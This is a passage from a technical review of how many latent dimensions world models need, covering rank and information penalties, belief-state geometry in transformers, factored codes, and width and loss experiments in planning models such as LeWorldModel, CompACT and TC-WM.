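The block-pushing task shows why that caution matters. Its actions have two dimensions, but its still scenes have five degrees of freedom, which no smooth code can fit into two coordinates. Yet the model solved 90% of the tasks, which require moving and turning the block, so it probably keeps some of the necessary information in components with little variance.

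### Letting training choose the number

Instead of measuring the dimension afterwards, designers can provide a generous width and make each dimension costly to use. A rank-minimising autoencoder does this by placing several linear layers in a row between its encoder and decoder. These layers multiply out to a single matrix, so they do not let the network compute anything new, but they change which solutions training favours. If training penalises the sum of the squared weights, the cheapest way to build a matrix with singular values σᵢ (its strengths in different directions) from L layers costs

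L · Σ σᵢ^(2/L).

With one linear layer, a strength of 1 in a single direction and a strength of 0.71 in each of two directions both require a sum of squared weights of at least 1. With four layers, the minimum is 4 for the single direction and about 6.7 for the two. Training therefore tends to concentrate the signal in few directions, and the learned dimension is the number of singular values that stay well above zero. This method counts linear dimensions, so a circle counts as two even though it is a one-dimensional curve.

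Sparsity penalties push individual coordinates to zero, but different inputs can activate different coordinates. A one-hot code for 1,000 cells has one active coordinate at a time, yet it varies in 999 linear directions. Sparse codes like those of Kuang and colleagues therefore need not be low-dimensional. A penalty removes a dimension only if it sets the same coordinate to zero for every input.

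An information penalty can do that. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each latent coordinate a mean m and a noise level s, and training adds a cost of

(β/2) · (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, which makes the coordinate pure noise. If the coordinate has a total variance of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the average penalty is 2.3β. With β = 1 this equals 3.3 bits, the same number that rate-distortion theory gives for specifying a normally distributed variable to a tenth of its standard deviation. A coordinate stays in use only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty, so the number that survive depends on both the data and the designer's choice of β. Zhang and colleagues included this penalty in their pendulum networks but still used a separate estimator to set the final width.

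*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, a training method that makes a model use too many dimensions. Maes and colleagues push their encoder's latent states toward a bell-curve distribution with equal variance in all 192 directions, to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code. They suspect that this constraint hurts performance on TwoRoom.

Sub-JEPA applies the same pressure only within K fixed, randomly chosen subspaces, each with 192/K dimensions. Requiring equal variance in the full 192-dimensional space fixes 18,528 variances and covariances, whereas requiring it in 32 subspaces of six dimensions each fixes only 32 × 21 = 672. A theorem of Barvinok and Pataki on constraints of this kind implies that latent states confined to at most 36 directions could satisfy all 672.

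Zhao and colleagues kept the width at 192 and varied K. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks solved, averaged over six training runs:

| Model | TwoRoom | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Block pushing | Cube (robot arm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maes and colleagues | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 |
| Sub-JEPA, K = 1 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.0 |
| Sub-JEPA, K = 16 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 69.0 |
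| Sub-JEPA, K = 32 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 76.3 |
| Sub-JEPA, K = 64 | 92.0 | 74.3 | 9.0 | 67.7 |

With the best K for each task, success rose by 10.7 percentage points on TwoRoom and 9.0 on Cube. The gain of 1.3 points on Reacher is well within the variation between runs. The effective rank of the latent states also fell most on TwoRoom and Cube. This supports what Maes and colleagues suspected, although four environments are too few to show that lower rank generally goes with better planning.

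The collapse on block pushing is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that six dimensions are too few to test reliably for a bell-curve shape, particularly when an agent and an object interact closely. But performance on the cube task, which also involves moving an object, was best with six-dimensional subspaces. For now, K has to be chosen by validation on each task, so Sub-JEPA replaces one design choice with another instead of determining the number entirely from the data.

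### Dimensions used and dimensions required

Variance is a poor guide to importance because a network can rescale its latent state without changing the information in it. If an encoder multiplied each of the ten weak directions in the earlier spectrum by about 7.1, all twelve eigenvalues would equal 5 and the participation ratio would rise from 2.4 to 12. The next layer could undo this by dividing those directions by 7.1. A weak direction might also record whether a gripper is holding an object. Keeping only enough directions to explain 90% of the variance would discard it, and a planner without it could not tell whether moving the arm would move the object.

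Chen and colleagues tried to recover the double pendulum's physical variables from the top four principal components of their 64-number latent vectors, and then from the four variables learned by their second network. The typical error in the second arm's angular velocity was 322 degrees per second with the principal components and 127 with the learned variables. The difference was much smaller for that arm's angle, at 17 degrees against 10. Curvature probably contributes to the principal components' large velocity error, since an angle that goes full circle takes up two linear directions and leaves fewer for velocity.

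A network may also use more dimensions than its task requires. If a television plays behind the robot and the encoder represents the picture, every estimator in this section may count the picture's variation, even if no decision depends on it. Training also affects this number, since Sub-JEPA and the model of Maes and colleagues have different effective ranks in the same environments. To find out which dimensions are needed for control, researchers would have to remove directions from the latent state, including those with very little variance, and measure how much worse the planner does.

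## Training experiments on data with known hidden structure

When researchers measure the dimension of an ordinary trained network's latent states, they have no correct answer to compare it with. An unexpected number could come from the world, the training method or the estimator. One solution is to write a generator, a program that produces the training data from hidden states. Before training, researchers work out what an ideal predictor of that data would have to keep track of. From this they predict how many dimensions the latent states should have and how they should be arranged. They then train a network on the data without giving it the hidden states.

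### The geometry of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a generator with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. In a version from later experiments, the generator stays in the same hidden state with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the letter that matches its current state with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. One letter is weak evidence about the state, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many letters.

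The belief state here consists of three probabilities, which Bayes' rule updates after each letter. If all three states start equally likely, an A changes the belief to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second A then changes it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B instead gives about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Since the probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, so after many letters the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

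Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. They used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from its 64 final-layer activations, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. A regression on 64 activations might produce such a pattern by accident, so they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where the fractal was still clear. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, all the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

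With this generator, different beliefs also give different probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have much the same representations as one that represented beliefs. A second generator, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore distinguished histories that have the same next-bit probabilities but different probabilities for later bits, as full prediction requires.

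However, Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they combined the activations of all layers. No single layer contained them in linear form, so counting dimensions in one layer could have missed part of the state. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear code, so such a code is not strictly necessary.

### Joint and factored codes

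Most worlds have parts, and a belief about several parts can need far fewer dimensions if the code treats them separately. Suppose a world has two hidden switches, each on or off. A joint code represents the probabilities of all four combinations, which requires three numbers because the fourth follows from the rest. A factored code needs only two numbers, the probability that each switch is on.

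If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the switches are independent, the joint probabilities are the products 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, and the factored code loses no information. If an observer instead knows only that the switches match, both-on and both-off each have probability 0.5. The factored code then stores 0.5 for each switch, the same as it would for an observer who knew nothing.

For N parts whose latent vectors have d₁, d₂, …, d_N entries, the two codes need

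joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions,
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers learn factored representations* that the factored code loses no information if beliefs about the parts start out independent and the parts are conditionally independent. Conditional independence here means that an observer who has the latest token (the symbol the generator emits) can update the belief about each part without using the beliefs about the others.

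They tested this with five parts. Three were three-state generators like the one above. The other two followed a process called Bloch Walk, which also has a three-entry latent vector but can't be reproduced by any generator with finitely many hidden states. At each step, each part emitted one symbol, and the researchers merged the five symbols into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. Nothing in a token's number indicated that it stood for five symbols. The joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored code needs 5 × 2 = 10.

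Principal component analysis suits this comparison because it counts linear directions. When the parts are independent, ten numbers determine either code, so both have an intrinsic dimension of at most ten, and a nearest-neighbour estimator would give similar answers for them. But the joint code curves through all 242 dimensions, and reaching 95% of its variance takes 135 components, compared with 10 for the factored code.

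Before training, about 100 components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. After training, 11 were enough, and linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five parts. The parts also occupied nearly separate directions. When Shai and colleagues varied one part at a time, the dimensions for the five parts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together.

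The transformer in the main experiment had only 120 coordinates, too few to hold the full joint code. Transformers with 480 coordinates, enough for either code, also favoured the factored one, which is stronger evidence of a preference. The preference was weaker in recurrent networks, where the number of components needed rose from about 10 with 32 coordinates to about 16 with 64.

The theorem also corrects a 2024 suggestion by Shai and colleagues that a network with the lowest possible prediction error needs as many dimensions as the smallest generator has states. Here the smallest generator would have 243 states, even counting each Bloch Walk as only three.

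### Parts that depend on each other

The parts can influence each other and still be conditionally independent. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five parts in a chain, so that the symbol from one part changed the rules of the next. This made the hidden states correlated, but each token still revealed all five symbols, which was enough to update the belief about each part separately. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

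They then broke conditional independence by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens were replaced, and a replaced token gives false evidence about all five parts at once, so beliefs about the parts become correlated and the factored code loses information.

At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near that number when ε was 0.05 or below, but with more noise they later expanded as the transformer learned to predict better.

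Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored codes, even when such codes make predictions worse. Another explanation is that beliefs about the individual parts improve prediction the most, so the network learns them first and the correlations later. The 95% threshold could also miss correlations that the network encodes with little variance. In either case, the number of dimensions measured early in training can be too low.

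### Interacting agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extend the theory to agents that observe and respond to each other's actions. They prove that any two parallel sequences can be described as the behaviour of two such agents. If an observer sees both agents' actions and starts with independent beliefs about them, the beliefs stay independent. Describing the process this way takes fewer dimensions only if each agent is simple, since otherwise one agent may have to be as complicated as the whole process.

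The main test was a game of "telephone", in which N agents in a ring each pass a signal to the next. Each agent has three memory states and three possible pending actions, which makes nine combinations. The joint code therefore needs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored code needs 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions versus 40. The beliefs vary little in many of these directions, so fewer components capture 95% of the variance. With three, four and five agents, the joint code would still need 19, 52 and 124 components. The trained transformers used far fewer, within one component of the number the factored code needs.

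Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened on the network's activations, which can show whether the network uses the information that linear regression finds in them. In a two-agent process, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The method did not work for every process they tried.

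Hiding one agent's actions increased the number of dimensions needed for prediction. The observer then has to consider what the hidden agent may have done, which makes its beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. In one process, the ideal belief went from 8 dimensions to about 22. The trained transformers went from 16 components on average to 27, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The increase agrees with the theory, although the numbers don't match it closely. A world model with a restricted view may therefore need a larger latent state than one that observes everything.

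### Recovering continuous variables

World models for robots usually have to represent continuous quantities such as positions. Klindt and colleagues study LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames. The encoder learns to give both observations in a pair similar codes, while the overall distribution of codes stays close to a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with equal variance in every direction. Maes and colleagues also use this Gaussian to prevent identical codes.

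They assume that N hidden variables change independently of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. In the main theorem the variables are Gaussian and follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old and new values. An unknown nonlinear process turns z into the observation. The theorem shows that training reaches its optimum exactly when the code is a rotation or reflection of z.

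The proof starts from the fact that, with the variances fixed, pulling the two codes together means maximizing each coordinate's correlation between one observation and the next. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose correlations across the pair are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one with half its variance in a quadratic part has only (0.9 + 0.81)/2 = 0.855. The best coordinates are therefore all linear. They also have to be uncorrelated with equal variance, so they must be a rotation or reflection of the hidden variables.

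Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within this class of worlds only Gaussian variables give the guarantee. For any other distribution, the most predictable function of a variable still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, but along a curve. The code then keeps the order of the values but distorts the distances between them.

Undistorted distances matter for planning. Another theorem shows that if the code is an exact rotation and the score used to rank plans doesn't change under rotation, then the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the world. Distance to an encoded goal doesn't change because the rotation moves the state and the goal together. The theorem assumes that the effects of actions in latent space are known, so it covers only the encoder's contribution to planning.

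The encoder was also tested on images of a simulated arm with two joints, using a code of two numbers. When the joint angles were Gaussian, linear regression on the code explained 95% of their variance. On recordings of a trained agent, it explained 80% of the variance for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist when the paired frames were eight steps apart, but 71% for the shoulder and none for the wrist when the frames were consecutive.

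However, the recordings differ from the theory in several ways at once. For example, 13.6% of the recorded shoulder angles were more than half a turn from zero, and no encoder could distinguish angles a full turn apart, because they produce the same image. A cleaner experiment changed only the shape of the distribution, from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, and linear recovery was best for the Gaussian.

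Even so, the block-pushing task is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The block moves only when the pusher touches it, so the variables don't change independently, and the block's angle is periodic.

### Codes that are too narrow or too wide

The theorem assumes that the code's width M equals the number of hidden variables N. To test what happens when they differ, Klindt and colleagues varied M in two artificial worlds, one with eight hidden variables and one with two. In the table, "recovery" is the share of variance in the hidden variables that a linear function of the code explains. "Linearity" is the share of variance in the code that a linear function of the hidden variables explains.

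| Hidden variables (N) | Width (M) | Recovery | Linearity | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.99 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.99 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 3.80 |

A code that is too narrow keeps some variables almost intact and drops the others, rather than storing all of them roughly. Which ones it keeps is an open question. In these worlds all the variables were equally predictable. If some were more predictable than others, the training objective would presumably favour the most predictable ones, which may not be the ones a planner needs.

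When the code had more coordinates than the world had variables, the extra coordinates mostly collapsed in the eight-variable world, but in the two-variable world the encoder filled some of them with nonlinear functions of the two variables. Recovery of the variables stayed high, but the extra coordinates distort distances, which the planning theorem requires the code to preserve. Something similar may happen when Maes and colleagues' model encodes a dot's position in 192 coordinates, though nobody has shown this.

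In both worlds, the participation ratio (the effective number of equally strong directions) equalled the encoder's width M up to M = N, the number of hidden variables, and was less than M at every larger width tested. Klindt and colleagues suggest using this to find N without access to the hidden variables, by training encoders of several widths and picking the widest one whose participation ratio still equals its width. But each observation in both worlds was a list of N numbers, so the method has not yet been shown to find a small N from large images.

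### Dimensions that actions can change

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, started from images. Their simplest world is a dot on a white 64-by-64-pixel canvas, and each action moves the dot by a chosen amount. The encoder turns each image into a code of 64 numbers. Training requires that the next code be predictable from the current code and the action, and that the action be recoverable from two successive codes.

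After training, two of the 64 principal components carried essentially all the variance. The model mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid in latent space. When training did not require the model to recover the action, it gave every image the same code.

Other versions of the world show that this method counts what the agent can control, not everything that varies in the image:

| World | Dimensions in the latent state |
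| --- | --- |
| Two dots, moved separately | 4 |
| Two dots, moved together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves randomly | 2 |
| Two separate dots, a pair moved together and a random dot | 6 |

A random dot adds two degrees of freedom to the image but none to the latent state. As with AC-State, the encoder can recover the action without encoding the dot, and encoding it would make the next code harder to predict. LeJEPA doesn't use actions, so its objective doesn't favor dropping a moving object that the agent can't control, provided the object's position is predictable from one frame to the next. The right number of dimensions therefore depends on the training objective, even when the world is completely known.

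In a further test, the agent was a triangle that could move and turn. When the actions controlled only its position, the code left out its orientation, so a decoder trained afterwards produced a blurred blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled rotation, the decoder produced a sharp triangle.

This kind of code can lose information about things that actions affect only indirectly, such as the block in the block-pushing task. A nonlinear probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation when Ivashkov and colleagues trained with action recovery, and 99% when they replaced it with the Gaussian requirement.

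### Data without a known generator

The generators that Shai and colleagues used in 2024 had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The researchers expect an exact belief state for natural language or a board game to need more dimensions than a transformer has, so any network trained on such data would have to compress the belief state. Experiments with these small generators can't show what a network would drop, because the full belief state fits easily.

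Factoring may be part of the answer. In 2026, Shai and colleagues argued that large models face extreme pressure to factor, because a joint code would be impossibly large. That is plausible, but the parts of a real scene or text are rarely exactly conditionally independent. The noise experiments suggest that in such cases the number of dimensions depends on how strong the remaining correlations are and how long training lasts.

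Real data also have no unique list of parts. Ehrlich and colleagues note that one process can have several valid factorisations, and it is unknown which a transformer would favour. They add that principal components can't be used to count features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In an artificial world, researchers can check for superposition by comparing the activations with the true beliefs, which they don't have for ordinary data.

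Researchers can still test whether a theory's consequences hold. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on natural photographs and used linear probes to detect nine properties that people had labelled, such as pose and background. The probes averaged 67.7% accuracy with LeJEPA, compared with 58.9% and 62.8% for two other methods trained on the same images. Guessing would give 50%. This fits the prediction that LeJEPA makes hidden variables easier to read out linearly, but testing nine labelled properties gives little evidence of how many variables the photographs contain.

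## Reinforcement learning experiments on the size and training of the latent state

Researchers can also evaluate a latent state by changing its width or training signal and measuring how often an agent that uses it still succeeds. These experiments are more informative about control than measuring variance is, but the agent's success also depends on the rest of the system.

### From 32 numbers to 75,264

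Designers have chosen latent states of very different sizes. Ha and Schmidhuber's driving agent used 32 numbers for the current frame and 256 for its recurrent memory. Its controller had 288 weights and a constant for each of three outputs, giving 867 parameters. PlaNet (2019), by Hafner and colleagues, planned in a latent space learned from images and led to the Dreamer series, whose agents practise inside their world models. MuZero (2020), from DeepMind, plays board games and Atari games with a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of moves. TD-MPC2 (2024), by Hansen, Su and Wang, controls simulated robots with a model that predicts latent states, rewards and values.

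DINO-WM takes its latent states from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, instead of training an encoder. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network, which represents each image patch with 384 numbers. A grid of 14 by 14 patches gives 75,264 numbers per image.

| System | Latent state | Main training signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) | 32 numbers per frame, plus a memory of 256 | Reconstruction, prediction of the next code |
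| PlaNet (2019) | 230 numbers, 200 of them a recurrent memory | Reconstruction, latent prediction, reward |
| MuZero (2020), on Atari | 9,216 numbers (a 6 × 6 grid with 256 each) | Reward, value, choice of moves |
| Dreamer 3 (2023 version) | 32 choices among 32 options each, plus a memory of up to 4,096 numbers | Reconstruction, latent prediction, reward |
| TD-MPC2 (2024), standard size | 512 numbers | Latent prediction, reward, value |
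| DINO-WM | 75,264 numbers per image | Prediction of pretrained features |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | 192 numbers per image | Latent prediction, Gaussian requirement |
| CompACT (2026) | 8 tokens per image, about 128 bits | Reconstruction from pretrained features, then token prediction |

These sizes are not directly comparable. Some include a memory of the whole history, while those for LeWorldModel and CompACT cover one image, although their predictors can take in several. The units also hold different amounts of information. Dreamer 3's 32 choices hold at most 160 bits, slightly more than CompACT's eight tokens, while LeWorldModel's 192 coordinates can hold up to 6,144 bits.

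Several latent sizes also come from a component rather than from the task. The small version of DINOv2 outputs 384 numbers per patch, and LeWorldModel's encoder is a standard small image network with an internal width of 192. The size can also vary within a single design. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start Dreamer 3 with 512 numbers on some groups of tasks and 256 on another, and describe the choice as a heuristic.

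### LeWorldModel's losses and its width test

A better way to study size is to vary the width of one system and leave the rest alone. Maes and colleagues did this for LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task. Their training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · G(Z).

The first loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state ẑₜ₊₁ and the encoding zₜ₊₁ of the actual next image. Giving every image the same encoding would reduce this loss to zero.

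The second loss, G, prevents that. It projects a batch of latent states Z onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that matches the bell curve in every direction must be the multidimensional Gaussian. The weight λ is 0.1 by default. Planning success stayed above 80% for λ from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5.

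In the width test, success fell when the latent state had fewer than about 184 coordinates and levelled off above that. A still scene in this task has only five degrees of freedom, so the threshold is about 37 times the intrinsic dimension. Maes and colleagues conclude that the method is robust as long as the latent state is wide enough, but they do not explain why it has to be so wide.

It is unlikely that the narrower codes lack room for the information. Even 100 coordinates could hold the block's position, the pusher's position and the sine and cosine of the angle many times over. Other changes that leave the width alone also reduce success considerably, as Maes and colleagues found on the same task:

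| Version of LeWorldModel | Tasks solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 96.0 |
| Smaller predictor | 80.7 |
| Larger predictor | 86.7 |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78.0 |
| Dropout of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 66.7 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it generalise better. Removing it from the predictor lowered success by 18 percentage points, with the latent state's width unchanged. A drop in success at a smaller width could also come from training.

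The simplest explanation for the gap between 5 and 184 is therefore that a wide latent state is easier to optimise, perhaps because it gives training more ways to separate different scenes. For the double pendulum, Chen and colleagues likewise reached a narrow code only by compressing wide vectors with a second network. The same two-stage procedure would test this explanation for LeWorldModel, but Maes and colleagues do not report trying it.

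The Gaussian requirement could also contribute. With exactly five coordinates, a continuous code for the block's angle has to leave a hole, as in the flat ring described earlier, whereas a Gaussian is densest at its centre. If the encoder shrank the hole, some scenes with opposite block angles would get nearly the same code. This conflict could cause trouble at five coordinates, but a few extra coordinates remove the topological obstacle, so it doesn't explain a threshold near 184. Maes and colleagues suspect that in TwoRoom it is hard to fill many directions with few degrees of freedom, which would even favour narrower codes. Testing different code widths with another safeguard against collapse would show how much the Gaussian requirement matters.

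Third, the model may benefit from a curved code. Extra coordinates can hold nonlinear functions of the state, such as whether the pusher is touching the block, and these may make the next latent state easier to predict. The results on sparse codes make this plausible, but Kuang and colleagues tested only widths of 384 and above. The threshold is also close to 192, the encoder's internal width, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the test partly measures the network's capacity. The width test itself provides no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

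### Planning with eight tokens

*Planning in 8 Tokens* takes the opposite approach and compresses each image into only 8 or 16 tokens. Its encoder, CompACT, takes patch features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without changing that network, and condenses them with a small added network. The added network is trained through a decoder that uses the tokens to fill in missing parts of a much more detailed code for the same image. The decoder can generate plausible textures, so the tokens don't need to store them.

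The main test is navigation from camera images. A world model predicts what the camera would see after each candidate series of movements, and the planner picks the series that ends closest to a goal image. The table gives the error of the planned path on two datasets, RECON and SCAND, and the time to plan one path. SD-VAE is the encoder of an earlier navigation model, and FlexTok is a general-purpose image encoder.

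| Encoder | Tokens per image | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND | Planning time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD-VAE | 784 | 1.262 | 1.065 | 178.8 |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.7 |
| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.5 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.8 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | 4.8 |

Planning was 37 times faster with eight tokens than with 784. The path error was 9% higher on RECON, which fits the paper's description of the accuracy as comparable, but 31% higher on SCAND, a substantial loss. Part of the speedup comes from the type of token. The model that uses the 784 continuous tokens generates each image through many rounds of noise removal, whereas CompACT's discrete tokens need far fewer steps.

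The number of tokens predicted accuracy poorly across encoders. CompACT's eight tokens gave better plans than FlexTok's 64 on both datasets, probably because FlexTok is trained to produce realistic images. In CompACT, halving the number of tokens raised the error by only about 3%.

Two training choices affected CompACT's error on RECON more than the choice between 784 tokens and eight did. With 16 tokens, the error was 1.330. It rose to 1.472 when training the encoder also changed the pretrained network, and to 1.480 when the world model was trained without random masking of past tokens.

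The tokens also kept information about movement. On robot videos, a network predicting the position of the robot's hand explained 72% of the variance in position using CompACT's 16 tokens and 68% using a 256-token code. However, this comparison somewhat favours CompACT, because the researchers had first tuned it on robot videos.

### Reconstruction and prediction

A pixel reconstruction loss makes the encoder keep detail that is useless for prediction, as in the corridor with random pictures. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) shows the harm this does in a small artificial world where each observation has 102 numbers. Two of them give a position, which changes by exactly the chosen action, and the other 100 are fresh random noise at every step.

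All 102 numbers vary about equally, so training an encoder only on reconstruction does not favour the position over the noise. The encoder recovered the position only when the latent state was nearly as wide as the observation. Scardecchia and Yang then added a contrastive loss, which trains the model to distinguish the true next latent state from wrong ones. With both losses, the encoder recovered the position at every width they tried. At a width of 100, it reconstructed the observation nearly as well as with reconstruction alone, and the next latent state was almost 50 times easier to predict.

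A width test in this world would therefore show a threshold near 100 with reconstruction alone but not with the combined losses, even though the position has two coordinates in both cases.

Scardecchia and Yang next used videos of robot arms. They started from the image encoder of FLUX.1, an image generator, and trained it further, either with reconstruction alone or with an added prediction loss. They stopped training each version when it reached the same reconstruction error, then trained the same world model on each version's latent states.

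| Loss added to reconstruction | Components for 95% of the variance | Pixel error on unfamiliar robot setups (× 1,000) | Encoder updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 388 | 33.9 | 4,400 |
| Predict the next image's pixels | 445 | 34.2 | 8,900 |
| Contrastive prediction | 293 | 31.2 | 96,000 |
| Predict the next latent state | 177 | 29.1 | 156,500 |

Latent prediction more than halved the number of components without making reconstructions worse, so the number of linear dimensions depended heavily on the training signal. The smaller latent states were also easier for the world model to use, at least on unfamiliar robot setups, where latent prediction lowered the model's error by 14%, compared with only 3% on familiar ones. Latent prediction also needed about 35 times as many encoder updates.

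Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier video frame, so the latent state no longer had to encode an unchanging background. They trained every version for the same number of updates, then used the world models to estimate how well robot policies would do in reality. The models generated video in either ten steps or two. With ten steps, the correlation with real success rates was 0.51 for ordinary reconstruction and 0.62 for the new decoder with latent prediction, a difference within the margin of error. With two steps, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.67, respectively. The new decoder without a prediction loss reached only 0.15, so the benefit came from the prediction loss. These correlations come from one training run per version.

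These results help explain why many planning models leave out reconstruction, while video models such as Dreamer 4 train an encoder mainly to reconstruct and then freeze it. When Maes and colleagues added image reconstruction to LeWorldModel, success on block pushing fell from 96% to 86%. They suspect reconstruction makes the encoder store irrelevant visual details. The three runs with reconstruction varied a lot, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

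Fu and colleagues found the reverse with TC-WM, a model that reconstructs DINOv2 features instead of pixels. TC-WM uses a linear map to compress DINOv2's 384 numbers per patch to 256, and it aligns up to 64 of those 256 coordinates with the robot's joint and gripper readings. Without feature reconstruction, the latent states collapsed and planning success fell steeply on a task in which a robot arm lifts a cube. Prediction error was still very low, because a collapsed latent state is trivial to predict.

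The two findings are compatible. LeWorldModel's Gaussian requirement prevents collapse, so reconstruction only adds detail. TC-WM relies on reconstruction to prevent collapse, and the reconstruction target has already lost much of the fine visual detail.

TC-WM beat DINO-WM on all three robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut. A random projection of the DINOv2 features performed poorly, so TC-WM's smaller latent state alone does not explain its advantage. Removing the joint and gripper readings from training barely affected image quality but lowered planning success.

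The two blocks were less separate in practice than in the design. A linear probe on the 64 aligned coordinates explained 59% of the variance in the robot's readings, while a probe on the other 192 explained 68%. Fu and colleagues point out that the aligned block explains more per coordinate, but explained variance does not add up across coordinates, so the per-coordinate figure is not very informative. TC-WM's success therefore doesn't show that 64 coordinates are enough to encode the robot's state.

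### Predicting the action

Latent prediction can also discard information that matters for control. If two different pushes from the same position lead to different outcomes, but the encoder gives both outcomes the same code, the model can still predict the next latent state perfectly. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an inverse dynamics loss, which requires the action to be recoverable from two successive latent states.

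They prove that merging the outcomes of actions a₁ and a₂ makes some error in recovering the action unavoidable. If a₁ occurs with probability p and a₂ otherwise, and each action has d coordinates, the mean squared error per coordinate is at least

p(1 − p) · ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d.

For two equally common pushes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the minimum is 0.25 × 4 / 2 = 0.5. The best guess is (0, 0), halfway between the two.

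Shi and colleagues added this loss to LeWorldModel's design and kept the width at 192. They also gave the scene in each training recording one of up to 36 looks, without changing the recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | One look, without action loss | One look, with it | Many looks, without it | Many looks, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block pushing (24 looks) | 72.2 | 87.5 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
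| TwoRoom (36 looks) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| Cube (24 looks) | 60.9 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| Reacher (24 looks) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In block pushing, the physical state and the latent width of 192 coordinates stayed the same, but success without the action loss fell from 72.2% to 9.1% when the scenes looked more varied. Adding the action loss restored most of the performance. If researchers had tested only the version without it, they might have concluded that 192 coordinates were too few for the more varied scenes.

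Two controls support the explanation that the action loss improves the encoder. Success fell from about 75% to 21% when Shi and colleagues prevented the loss from changing the encoder, and to 9% when they shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the movements. The benefit also depended on the Gaussian requirement. With VICReg, another safeguard against collapse, the action loss raised success only from 5% to 26%.

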